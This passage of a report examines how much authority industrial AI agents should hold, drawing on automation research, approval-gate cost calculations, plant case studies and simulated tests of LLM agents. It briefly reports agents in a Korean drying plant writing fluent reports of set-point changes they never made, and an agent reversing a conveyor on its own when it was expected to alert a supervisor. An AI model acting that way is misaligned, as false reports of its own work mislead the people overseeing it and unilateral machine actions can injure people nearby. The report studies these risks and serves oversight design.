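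Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing them. Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" when the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator. The operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

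The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. Neither this report nor Bainbridge's work from the same year was an experiment. Bainbridge built her argument from other people's studies, and her strongest evidence concerns manual control and watching displays. She extended the argument to scheduling and fault diagnosis, the tasks a factory agent would take over. The extension is plausible, since a scheduler who hasn't built a schedule for a year will be slow when the agent stops working.

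She suggested that the plant stop the process automatically if doing so is simple and inexpensive, so that no operator has to intervene. Otherwise, operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She added that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because they give operators the least practice. Later researchers instead proposed intermediate levels of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses these levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that operators know what the system is doing when they have to act.

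Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions preserves less of that person's skill than it might appear to. Bainbridge wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who worked out the action personally, and gets no practice in being "intelligent". A maintenance planner who accepts 30 repair orders a week isn't practising how to write them, and has to keep writing some to retain that skill.

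### A person approves every change

Human-centred automation is the principle that people must keep the final authority. Inagaki attributes it to Charles Billings and David Woods, who both studied aviation. They were mainly concerned with who decides when a task passes between person and machine, but Inagaki takes the principle to exclude everything from level 6 upwards. In the late 1990s, a committee of the US National Research Council took a similar position on air traffic control. It wanted computers to do most of the information gathering and analysis, and human controllers to make the decisions, with an exception for certain decision aids.

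TechTarget argues that human verification remains important in factories as long as companies can't prove that their agents are reliable, because a bad recommendation can damage equipment or hurt the people around it. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would catch the errors.

A better reason for requiring approval is that people know things about the plant that its software doesn't. An operator who saw the technician switch the haul-off to manual can refuse the agent's recommendation of a lower speed for that reason, even though no engineer wrote a rule about it. Approval also comes before the irreversible step, which matters most for a purchase order.

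Inagaki points out that computers fail, and that operators may have to monitor a computer carefully all the time if it has the authority to act. Approval requests have the advantage that operators know when to pay attention and which change to check.

Critics reply that a reviewer who sees mostly good proposals will stop reading them. If 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, the reviewer sees 49 good ones for every bad one, and a pop-up that is nearly always right may hold attention no better than Bainbridge's quiet display. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers catch, but the theory suggests sending them fewer requests, chosen by how much is at stake.

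Bainbridge's "impossible task" is harder to answer. She held that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. A language-model agent's explanation can be easy to follow and still be false. The agents in the Korean drying plant wrote fluent reports of set-point changes they had never made. A reviewer therefore needs to see the vibration readings, the stock count and the supplier's message themselves, next to the agent's explanation.

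Checking also takes work. Bainbridge mentions a study, presented by A. R. Ephrath at a 1980 symposium, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. If a maintenance planner has to repeat the whole diagnosis to judge a repair order, the agent saves no time, but approval without that work is a weaker check. Most plants will have to compromise by quickly checking the facts that most often turn out wrong.

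### The agent acts alone within limits

Russ Ford, who heads projects and automation solutions at Honeywell, argues in BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026) that agents should carry out routine procedures while people monitor them and step in when conditions exceed the agent's authority. His examples include responses to faulty sensors, routine start-ups and shutdowns, shift handovers and logbook entries. He says the agent may reason with a language model, but fixed engineering rules must constrain anything it does to the plant. Honeywell sells industrial automation, so Ford has a commercial interest in this arrangement.

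The strongest argument for letting an agent act without approval is that a person may not have time to give it. William Rouse, an early researcher on computer aids for pilots, wrote in 1988 that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. A person with enough time to instruct and supervise the aid could probably do the task alone. Even Bainbridge accepted that failures which develop within seconds require an automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

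Inagaki modeled this argument mathematically for an aircraft whose engine appears to fail during take-off. The pilot should brake below a certain speed but continue the take-off above it, because too little runway remains to stop. The model allows for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and differences in how serious each mistake is. Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with that when the computer decides, and found that the pilot should have authority well below the critical speed. Just below that speed, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

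The need for speed is a good reason to let software slow an extruder when the pressure climbs quickly, but a poor reason to let an agent buy resin without approval, because the purchase doesn't have to happen within seconds. Anyone who claims that an agent must act alone to be fast enough should say how fast the situation changes, with a figure. The optimiser at Daesan, for example, had time to wait for a veto.

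Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure for a nuclear plant in which a steam-generator tube has ruptured and someone must shut off the coolant in one pipe. They compared automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Level 5, which requires approval, was best on neither measure. However, the operators were a computer model, and neither measure counted the value of stopping a wrong action.

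Bainbridge's argument is a stronger objection to supervision by exception than to approval. Ford would keep people involved in ambiguous cases, safety-critical decisions, emergencies and new situations that past data doesn't cover. This list is sensible, but it is almost exactly the set of leftover tasks Bainbridge warned about. Under Ford's plan, the operator would no longer do routine start-ups but would still have to handle an abnormal one. A company that adopts the plan should budget for simulator training or have operators do some of the routine start-ups. Ford recommends tracking response times and how much of the plant each operator supervises. If the company uses the agent to give each operator more lines to watch, operators will know less about each line.

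Automatic correction can also hide a developing fault, a problem Bainbridge called camouflage. The controls compensate for a failing part until they no longer can, so the operator never sees the trend that would have been a warning. Suppose the pipe plant's agent lowers the speed a little each day to keep the pump's vibration steady. The vibration chart looks normal while the bearing wears out. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic system check for unusual corrections as well as unusual readings. On the extruder, such a check could trigger an alarm well before the speed reaches the limit on total change.

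Which cases count as exceptions is still an open question. Some companies plan to have one agent supervise the others, but TechTarget argues that people must still decide which rules matter and when an exception should stop the process. A supervising agent applies only the rules it has, so neither agent would notice if a rule about the haul-off were missing.

### A simple test for an approval gate

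Part of the disagreement concerns quantities that a company can estimate. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on the probability of a failure, the rates of misses and false alarms for each, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. A similar calculation, meant only as an illustration and using invented figures, can show when it is worthwhile to add a human reviewer to an agent.

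Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, $L$ the loss if the plant carries out a wrong one, and $B$ the benefit of a good one. Without a gate, the average value of a proposal is

$$(1-p)B-pL$$

A reviewer stops a share $q$ of the wrong actions but also refuses a share $f$ of the good ones. Each review costs $D$, including the delay. With a gate, the average value becomes

$$(1-p)(1-f)B-p(1-q)L-D$$

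Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the gate pays when

$$p\,q\,L>D+(1-p)\,f\,B$$

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of reviewing plus the benefit lost when the reviewer refuses a recommendation by mistake.

Suppose that 2% of proposals are wrong, a wrong action costs $50,000 and a good one earns $2,000. A review costs $100, and the reviewer refuses 5% of good proposals, so requiring approval costs an average of $198 per proposal in review and lost earnings. A reviewer who stops 60% of the errors prevents an average loss of $600 per proposal, for a net gain of $402. A reviewer who stops 15% prevents only $150, for a net loss of $48. The break-even point is just under 20%. Two managers who agree on how reliable the agent is could therefore disagree about requiring approval, because they have different opinions of the reviewer.

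A veto period usually lowers the review cost, since nobody has to respond to a good proposal, and fewer good proposals fail. But it also lowers $q$, because an operator who is away from the console can't stop any proposals.

Averages can mislead even when they are correct. Suppose half of the wrong actions cost $5,000 each and the reviewer stops all of them, while the other half cost $95,000 each and the reviewer stops only 20%. The average loss is still $50,000 and the reviewer still stops 60% of the errors, but the gate prevents $240 of loss per proposal instead of the $600 that the averages imply. This pattern is quite likely because a decimal slip is easier to see than a plausible wrong diagnosis.

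Average losses can understate the case for human approval when errors are rare but disastrous. An error that occurs once in 100,000 proposals and costs $20 million adds $200 to the average loss per proposal. A reviewer who stops 60% of such errors saves $120 per proposal, less than the $198 that the gate costs. But a company that couldn't survive a $20 million loss has good reason to pay more than the average suggests, and dollar figures are a poor basis for decisions about risks to life. It is usually better to remove the dangerous action from the agent's reach and keep the safety instrumented system independent, so that a tired reviewer isn't the last barrier.

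Errors may also be linked. A loose sensor that misleads the agent can mislead the reviewer too, so $q$ is lowest when $p$ is highest. The same false diagnosis may then lead to a lower speed, an unnecessary repair and a purchase order in one morning. The formula would treat these as three independent chances to catch a mistake, but a reviewer who accepted the first will probably accept the others.

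### Authority that widens with evidence

$p$ is the hardest number to obtain, at least for a new agent, and this is the main argument for requiring approval at first and removing it step by step as the agent's record grows. Ford supports a version of this in BizTech. He would test agents on training simulators and digital twins, which are simulations matched to a particular plant, before giving them authority in production. He would also set approval thresholds by risk, so an agent could update a logbook alone but might need explicit authorisation to change a critical process. TechTarget links the need for verification to what companies can prove, which implies that the need could shrink. The engineers at Daesan worked this way in the 1990s.

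The invented figures illustrate how much evidence such a step might take. With a reviewer who stops 60% of errors, the gate costs more than it saves once $p$ falls below about 0.66%. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below that threshold, the company would need about 450 proposals in a row without an error. At five proposals a day, that takes three months, and a single error would lengthen the trial.

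The calculation assumes that someone can tell whether each proposal was right. Shadow running alone can't establish that, and in advisory mode no one sees the result of a proposal the operator refused. The calculation also assumes that the 450 cases resemble the ones to come. Three months of steady production show little about how the agent would handle a late truck and a failing pump together. If the supplier replaces the underlying language model, the company is relying on the record of a different agent.

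Poor reviewers make it easier to justify removing the approval gate, even though the agent is no safer. With a reviewer who stops only 15% of errors, the break-even error rate rises to about 2.6%, and about 113 proposals without an error would be enough to justify dropping the gate. At a 2.6% error rate, wrong actions would cost an average of about $1,300 per proposal with no reviewer. Before concluding that approval is useless, the company should check whether better information or fewer requests would improve the reviews.

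Authority can also depend on the situation. Inagaki describes rules that shift control when a specified event occurs, and considers them the easiest kind to implement. The pipe plant could let the agent adjust the extruder without approval in normal running, but require approval whenever a technician has switched a linked machine to manual.

Widening the agent's authority brings back Bainbridge's problem, because after a year without approvals the operators will have less recent practice than when the trial began. If the agent then makes a serious error and the company requires approval again, its reviewers may stop fewer mistakes than the 60% on which the original decision was based. The company would have to measure $q$ again, and perhaps retrain the reviewers, before relying on them.

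## Results from working plants

A company that wants to give an agent more authority needs evidence from plants that already run one, and there is little for language-model agents. For *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for publications on industrial agents built on foundation models, the broadly trained models that include large language models. From 2,341 publications, they kept 88 that described an actual application, implementation or case study.

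These 88 systems were graded on the technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles at level 1 to routine operation at level 9. Sixty-six (75.0%) were at levels 4 to 6, as laboratory prototypes or in early validation. Eight (9.1%) were at levels 7 to 9, and even level 7 can mean a prototype. Only 19 of the 88 concerned production and manufacturing control. The others dealt with power grids, computer networks, engineering design, logistics and similar fields. If each field had the same share of mature systems, about two of the eight would be for production and manufacturing control.

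Most of these agents help people rather than run equipment. Assisting a user was among the purposes in 71 of the 88 papers, control in 23, planning in 15 and scheduling in 11. In an older review, which mostly covered industrial agents from before language models, planning made up 35.6% of all purposes and user assistance didn't appear. Henkel and colleagues suggest that planning may have become less common because language models' output is unreliable. The most commonly reported limitation in the 88 papers was narrow testing, for example only in simulation or at a single site.

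The 9.1% figure may be too low for late 2026. The search ended on 8 September 2025, and 80 of the 88 papers dated from 2024 or 2025, so the field was moving fast. Companies also keep working systems confidential, and their engineers have little reason to publish once a system has left the prototype stage. The figure could also be too high, because the reviewers often had to infer a system's readiness from how its developers described their tests.

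The review excludes systems without a foundation model, so it doesn't cover the longest-running cases described below, at the chemical company Evonik Oxeno, in Google's data centres and at a Japanese synthetic-rubber plant. The models in those cases predict or control a process and don't handle language. *AI in chemical engineering* (2026) does review such methods, but still places autonomous operations largely at the research stage. It describes the near-term value as coming from tools that help engineers with their existing work.

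Surveys of manufacturers can measure opinion more easily than practice. In a 2021 survey by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, 42% of 534 decision-makers at 390 manufacturing companies expected AI for process optimisation to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years (Yokogawa, 2022). The respondents were potential customers making a forecast, and Yokogawa sells the technology. A 2026 study by ARC Advisory Group, a market research firm, covers AI that carries out plant decisions rather than only recommending them, according to Imubit, a software company that the study ranks among the leaders. The study's ranking of suppliers shows that a market exists, but not how many customers have switched the software to closed-loop mode.

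### What vendors offer

Vendors describe what their software may do in more detail than how well it performs. Canadian Mining Journal's *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* describes advisory agents that the automation company Emerson is adding to its AspenTech programs. One answers questions about simulations of chemical processes. Another helps to create production plans, evaluates disruptions and supports decisions on buying crude oil. The wording implies that a person still makes the purchase.

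In announcing a joint pilot, Evonik and Imubit (2026) say that Imubit's software starts with advice and moves, "when appropriate", to "governed automation". Yokogawa's software is meant for direct control of a process, although the Japanese plant described below began with six months of advice. In February 2023, Yokogawa began offering the software as a service on edge controllers, which are small computers near the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023). Honeywell's Experion Cognition, introduced in June 2026, makes recommendations and acts on abnormal situations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026).

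In these examples, vendors claim the most authority for their agents over process equipment and the least over purchases, which is consistent with purchases being harder to undo. Some other products are still planned. The trade magazine Chemical Processing lists several announcements from October 2026, including a Honeywell platform to support operating decisions at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria. It also lists a plan by Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to develop agents for control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy use.

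### Better advice or direct control

A saving in closed-loop mode can have two causes. The model may choose better settings than the operators did, and the software may apply them sooner or more often than a person would. A company can get the better settings in advisory mode, without giving the agent any authority, so only the faster or more frequent adjustments are an argument for removing the person.

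Suppose the pipe plant measures its electricity use per tonne of pipe. Let $E_0$ be the figure when operators choose the settings themselves, $E_1$ when they enter an agent's recommendations, and $E_2$ when the same agent writes its settings directly. The total saving is

$$E_0-E_2=(E_0-E_1)+(E_1-E_2)$$

With invented values of 400, 376 and 368 kWh, the total saving is 8%. Six percentage points come from the agent's advice and two from no longer asking operators for approval. That second change would instead raise electricity use if the operators had been refusing the agent's worst recommendations.

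To measure both terms, a plant has to run in all three ways with the same model under similar conditions. In practice, a company tends to improve the model while it widens the agent's authority, and the feedstock, weather and demand change too. Choosing the mode at random for each day or week would separate the effect of the mode from most of these other changes, although a slow process needs time to settle after every switch.

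### Evonik Oxeno: operators make the change

Evonik Oxeno makes chemicals from hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms. Its models run in advisory mode at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One application is distilling 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points, and when these are close together it takes a lot of steam. Companies often run such plants with a safety margin so that the product always meets its purity specification, and this margin uses extra energy.

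A detailed simulation could find a more economical setting, but it runs too slowly to keep up with a changing feedstock. According to Evonik's company magazine, the engineers got around this by training fast AI models on a simulation's results. They built the simulation from physical laws and measured material data, checked it against real operating data, and used it to calculate more than a million operating scenarios. These include conditions that are rare or absent in the plant's own records. The trained models read live process data and put a recommendation on the operators' dashboard within seconds.

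Evonik's researchers published the results in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* on 14 October 2026. According to Chemical Processing, they found that daily steam consumption fell by 6% on average after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within its specification. Operators reviewed each recommendation before adjusting the plant, so the 6% is an estimate of the value of advice alone, $E_0-E_1$.

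The company magazine also gives a figure of about 6%, but for *specific* steam consumption, meaning steam per tonne of product. This is the better measure of what the dashboard achieved, because total steam use also falls when a plant makes less product. Suppose a column uses 100 tonnes of steam a day to make 200 tonnes of product. If demand drops and it makes 188 tonnes at the same efficiency, daily steam use falls by 6%, but steam per tonne stays the same.

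Both figures come from comparing the plant with its own past. A cleaner heat exchanger or an easier feedstock could explain part of the drop, and so could operators paying more attention to steam because a new screen displays it. Chemical Processing says only that the dashboard "was associated with" the reduction. Switching the dashboard off for several weeks would help separate these explanations.

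Evonik adds that CO₂ emissions fell by more than 8.8%. If all of those emissions came from making steam, they should have fallen by about the same 6%, so the two percentages probably have different bases. The magazine also reports the project team's estimate that long-term savings of 9 to 18% are possible. The difference between 6% and 18% can't be credited to future automation.

Evonik is now developing the automatic transfer of results to the plant's controls. For now, operators decide whether to act on the results, and this is the safeguard. Handing control back to them is hardly a problem, because if the dashboard fails, they run the column as they did before 2024. Freilich saw the same merit in operating guides in 1959.

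Another part of Evonik is testing advice from software made by an outside supplier, Imubit. The pilot began in Singapore in April 2026. The software estimates how long a catalyst will last and lets engineers compare possible operating strategies. The companies say they will also establish performance baselines and ways of measuring the results, and will conduct a review before any decision on deployment. This order is sensible because a company that defines its baseline after seeing the results can, even unintentionally, pick one that makes the software look better.

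### Google: from recommendations to direct control

Like many industrial processes, the cooling systems in Google's data centres have pumps, fans and limits on temperature and pressure. Google has run them in both advisory and closed-loop mode.

In the first version, neural networks recommended settings, and data-centre managers decided whether to apply them. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation wouldn't push the building past its operating limits. Google (2016) tested the system on a live data centre by switching the recommendations on and off, and reported 40% less energy use for cooling. This is a stronger design than comparing one year with the next, because the equipment and much of the weather stay the same. But a building cools and warms slowly, so the effects of one period can carry over into the next, and Google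 published results from one test day, which it described as typical.

Google also reported the result in terms of power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that its computers use. A PUE of 1.12, for example, means an overhead of 12% for cooling, electrical losses and everything else. The overhead fell by 15%. If cooling was the only part that changed and made up a share $c$ of the overhead, then

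$$0.40\,c=0.15,\qquad c\approx 0.38$$

so cooling accounted for a little over a third of it. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* gives the result as a 15% cut in PUE itself. That would take a data centre from 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible, since the whole building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

In 2018, Google gave AI direct control of data centre cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) presents this as the next step after recommendations that people had to implement. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that Google made the change because the recommendations took too much operator effort and supervision. That reason concerns workload and is not evidence that the managers were choosing badly.

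Every five minutes, the new system collects readings from thousands of sensors and feeds them to neural networks in the cloud, according to Heat Pumping Technologies' *Google puts cooling under AI control* (2018). The software then sends its chosen actions back to the data centre, where the local control system verifies them before carrying them out. Packt Hub's *Google gives artificial intelligence full control over cooling its data centers* reports eight safety mechanisms in all, and Google's operators continued to supervise the system.

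Under direct control the improvement was 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer. The difference between this and the earlier 40% doesn't show that automation made the cooling worse, because the 40% comes from switching recommendations on and off at a live site and the 30% is an average for a later system at several data centres.

The rise from 12% to 30% is more informative because the software already had control at the start of those nine months, so removing the human step can't explain it. Google attributed the rise to more training data, and ITWeb quotes someone who watched the system learn to use winter weather to produce colder water, which saved energy. But over nine months that begin in summer and end in spring, savings would grow towards winter even if the model learned nothing.

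Direct control probably accounts for some of the saving. With a five-minute cycle, the system can change the settings 288 times a day, and no manager would want to review every change. But if most of the saving comes from a few good settings a day, a manager could enter those. Google would have to run the 2018 model in advisory mode for a while to find out how much direct control adds.

### Yokogawa at the Yokkaichi plant

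The longest public record of a learning system in direct control of a chemical process comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR Corporation when the project started in August 2020 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Its distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, maintain the product's purity and use as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. Rain or a sudden change in temperature could disrupt all three.

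Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said in a 2026 talk that the company chose the column because conventional controllers hadn't managed it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The company didn't want to replace conventional control where it already worked. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the talk. Yokogawa sponsored the article, and the talk took place at its user conference.

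The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. For this column, a simple reward at each step might be

$$r=-a\,(h-h^*)^2-b\,s-c\,m$$

where $h$ is the liquid level, $h^*$ is its target, $s$ is the steam used and $m$ measures how far the product is from its specification. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ express how much the engineers care about each. If $b$ is too large, the program will save steam at the expense of quality. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, called the design of the reward the key to the method.

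Most closed-loop optimisers change only set points. Yokogawa's software sets the valve openings itself, so a wrong output reaches the process more directly. The companies introduced this direct control in stages.

| Stage | Who moved the valves | What the companies looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a simulator | Operators, as before | Whether the program could learn to control a model of the column |
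| Comparison with past data | Operators, as before | Stability, and what the program would have done when problems occurred |
| Six months of advice | Operators, entering the settings they accepted | Stability, product quality, and whether experienced operators were satisfied |
| Test in closed-loop mode, 17 January to 21 February 2022 | The software | Whether it could run for 35 days and make saleable product |
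| Routine use | The software | Performance across seasons and maintenance shutdowns |

Engineers sent the program back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear. According to Sakura, the 35-day test needed no manual takeover and produced nothing outside the specification. Yokogawa announced the test as AI running "a chemical plant", although the software controlled two valves on one column.

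In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35-day test from operators who wanted to know if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The staff explain that the software can operate both valves at the same time, which a person can't do. If those operators had been asked to approve the AI's actions, they might well have refused some good ones, which would have raised $f$, the share of good proposals that a reviewer turns down.

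#### The steam saving

Yokogawa reported a 40% reduction in steam consumption and CO₂ emissions over almost a year, compared with conventional manual control. According to a footnote, the reduction is relative only to the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level. In a hypothetical column that used 100 tonnes of steam a day, 20 of them to maintain the level, a 40% saving would be eight tonnes, or 8% of the total. Control Global reported about 40% less steam without mentioning this restriction.

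The two companies measured the result themselves, and they chose a column where existing control was weakest. A 40% result is probably too much to expect on a column that a conventional controller already controls adequately.

The 40% also combines both terms of the saving, the better choice of settings and the benefit of applying them without a person, because it compares manual control ($E_0$) with closed-loop control ($E_2$). The second term is probably substantial here, since the software can move two valves together and doesn't have to wait for an operator who is busy elsewhere. The six months in which operators entered the program's settings by hand could provide $E_1$. Comparing steam use in those months with steam use under closed-loop control, adjusted for weather and any changes to the model, would show how much direct control added.

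#### Four years of use

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in 2023. Sakura says the system has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. This is far better evidence of reliability than the original 35 days in winter because it covers several summers, shutdowns and changes in feedstock.

Four years without such a problem doesn't establish that these problems are very rare. If they occurred at random with a constant average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be $e^{-4\lambda}$. That chance is still 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.75, so the four-year record can't exclude, at 95% confidence, a rate of about one problem every 16 months. A company may find that rate acceptable for a column with working alarms and a separate safety system.

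The operating record may also cover more than one model. In 2023 Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa later reported that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the later report weakens the claim that the model worked in the modified plant without being changed.

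Fixed rules limited what the software could do, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active. Operators could stop the software at any time and return to the ordinary control system. Sakura's principle was that the model was "never the only safety barrier". The staff are building a new version of the model that should hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and they can go back to the present version if the new one fails.

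Returning to the ordinary control system is harder than it sounds, because on this column that system had never managed the two valves. An operator must again adjust them every 15 minutes. In 2022 everyone on the shift had recent practice at this. After four years of automatic operation, some will be out of practice and newer colleagues may never have done it, which is the situation Bainbridge described. The staff say they learn new techniques from watching the software, but they still need practice to carry them out by hand.

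The companies widened the software's authority to reduce the operators' workload and save steam. JSR also did so because it was worried about replacing its older, experienced workers. Their retirement makes the loss of practice more serious, because they are the people who could take over the valves.

### Honeywell at Borouge

Honeywell demonstrated Experion Cognition in June 2026 at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The software at Evonik and Yokkaichi looks for efficient settings in a defined part of the process, whereas Honeywell's agents are supposed to detect abnormal situations in the control room and deal with them on the operator's behalf. This work is less predictable, and plants have usually left it to people.

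Honeywell's reasons resemble those at Yokkaichi. According to Hydrocarbon Processing, the company argues that long-serving operators are retiring and that its agents can help less experienced ones run a plant as a veteran would. It also expects each operator to take responsibility for more of the plant. These two aims conflict when the agents fail, because an operator with little experience would then have to handle an unusual fault in a larger area. Russ Ford of Honeywell has argued for keeping people involved in emergencies and in new situations that past data doesn't cover, so much depends on how the company distinguishes a routine abnormality from a new one.

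The announcement describes the demonstration as a live proof of concept that showed "potential" for a significant increase in efficiency and for better reliability. This is a vendor's expectation and isn't comparable with Evonik's 6% or even Yokogawa's 40%. The head of Honeywell's process automation business says in the announcement that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but Borouge plans only to continue demonstrating the technology and assess whether to extend it to the rest of Ruwais and to its other sites.

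Borouge's chief operating officer calls the project the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations. By then, Yokogawa's software had been controlling a column in a petrochemical process for four years, and Texaco had put a refinery unit under closed-loop computer control in 1959. A narrow enough definition of autonomy can support each claim to be first, so these claims don't help much in judging the industry's progress.

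Results from an agent of this kind will be harder to measure than a steam saving. Steam use can be measured every day, but serious abnormal situations are uncommon, and when an agent prevents one, engineers have no direct way of knowing how bad it would have been. If an agent reduces the feed to a reactor and nothing happens, it may have averted a shutdown or cut production for no reason. Borouge could start by running the agents in shadow mode in one control room while operators handle the alarms as usual. For every abnormal situation, engineers would record what the agent would have done and when, how long the operators took, and how the process recovered. They should also count the actions the agent proposed when nothing was wrong, because a closed-loop agent would have disturbed a normally running plant each time.

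## Tests of language-model agents in simulated plants and supply chains

Companies have published little about how often language-model agents make wrong decisions in working plants. Simulated tests provide partial evidence, because researchers know the right answer in advance and can repeat the same problem many times. Most of the tests described here used models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably score higher on some of them, so the kinds of error matter more than the exact scores.

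### Plant control

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested a retry loop much like the one Vyas and colleagues later used for simulated tanks. If a proposal fails the simulated test, a separate agent rewrites the prompt before the next attempt. Their laboratory at Imperial College London receives funding from the automation company ABB.

Their first task was planning. A diagram lists the states a plant can be in and the states that may follow each one. Given a faulty state and a normal one, the model had to name a permitted route between them. The researchers generated 20 random diagrams at each of ten sizes, from 4 states to 25, and allowed up to five retries. Averaged over the ten sizes, the results were:

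| Model | Valid route at the first attempt | Valid route after up to five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 53% | 61% |

Retrying corrected every bad plan from the two OpenAI models but few of Llama's. On diagrams with 20 or 25 states, Llama found a valid route at the first attempt in 25% of cases and after five retries in 30%. If every retry had been a fresh attempt with the same 25% chance, its success rate would have reached

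$$1-(1-0.25)^6\approx 82\%$$

The retries weren't independent, because some diagrams were probably too hard for the model and it often proposed a route it had already tried, although the prompt told it not to. A retry loop therefore helps a model that makes occasional mistakes much more than one that can't do the task. An ordinary route-finding program would solve all these diagrams without error, so the test measures how well models follow rules, and a plant would have no reason to use a language model for this job.

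The second task was to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. Every 30 seconds, the agent proposed a power setting for each heater. The researchers compared the agent with a PID controller, the standard basic controller, which calculates its correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

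The PID controller was more accurate than the language models, although according to the abstract the two approaches performed similarly. On the real heaters, its average error was 0.76 degrees, against 1.03 for GPT-3.5. In a simulation of the same heaters, the errors were 0.21 degrees for the PID controller, 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.82 for the newer GPT-4o and about 2 for two Llama models. The researchers give one figure for each setup, so the spread between repeated runs is unknown.

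The models' physics was often wrong. One response gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. Another ignored the heat that escapes into the room. In one comparison, a model's temperature prediction was off by 0.1 degrees at 3 seconds ahead and was 3.3 degrees too high at 30 seconds. Such errors can make validation reject a good setting, because one of the agents in the retry loop had to calculate the next temperature itself. If no proposal passed within the allowed attempts, the software applied the best one available. A factory would need the conservative fallback that Vyas and Mercangöz include in their general design.

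#### Routine events and exceptions

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes agents linked to a laboratory production line through a digital twin, which here means software that describes the line's current state and offers functions for operating it. In an early test with 50 requests in ordinary language, the line successfully carried out 88% of the agents' plans.

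A later test used 100 situations. In each, the agents read a series of events and had to issue the next command. For example, when a sensor detects a workpiece at a holder, the correct command is to read the workpiece's identification tag. Xia counted a command as correct only if it matched a reference answer, which may have penalised some acceptable alternatives.

GPT-4o was right in 81 of the 100 cases. It made no errors in the routine cases, which followed the line's standard procedures, but was right in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. (The percentages imply 68 routine cases and 32 exceptions.) The four other models scored between 29% and 75% overall.

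In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward. The reference answer was to alert a supervisor, but the agent ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. An experienced operator might try the same thing, but an agent can't see whether someone has a hand in the machine.

People also rated the models' reasons for their commands. GPT-4o's reasons in the exceptions averaged 4.0 out of 5, even though most of its commands there were wrong. An approver who judges a proposal by its explanation would probably accept many of those commands.

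Xia then trained the models further on examples of events paired with correct commands. GPT-4o's score rose to 100%, and three of the other models reached 95 to 97%. The fifth, a Mistral model, improved overall, but its score on exceptions fell from 19% to 9%. Xia cautions that such training is suitable only when engineers can describe the range of situations the agent will face. This is a serious restriction because the exceptions that most worry plant operators are those nobody has listed. Xia recommends conventional control for simple, repetitive tasks and describes the agents as assistants whose decisions people should still oversee.

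### Maintenance and diagnosis

An agent that orders repairs must find the relevant records before choosing an action. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this work. It was developed at IBM, which sells maintenance software, and contains 141 questions about chillers and air-handling units in a data centre, with 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders. Specialist agents handle sensor data, failure types, forecasts and work orders, and a coordinating agent combines their results.

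In one question, a user asks the agent to forecast a chiller's energy use for an upcoming week. The sensor shows zero power for the preceding days because the chiller was off. The agent should answer that it doesn't have enough data for a forecast, and it fails if it confidently gives a number.

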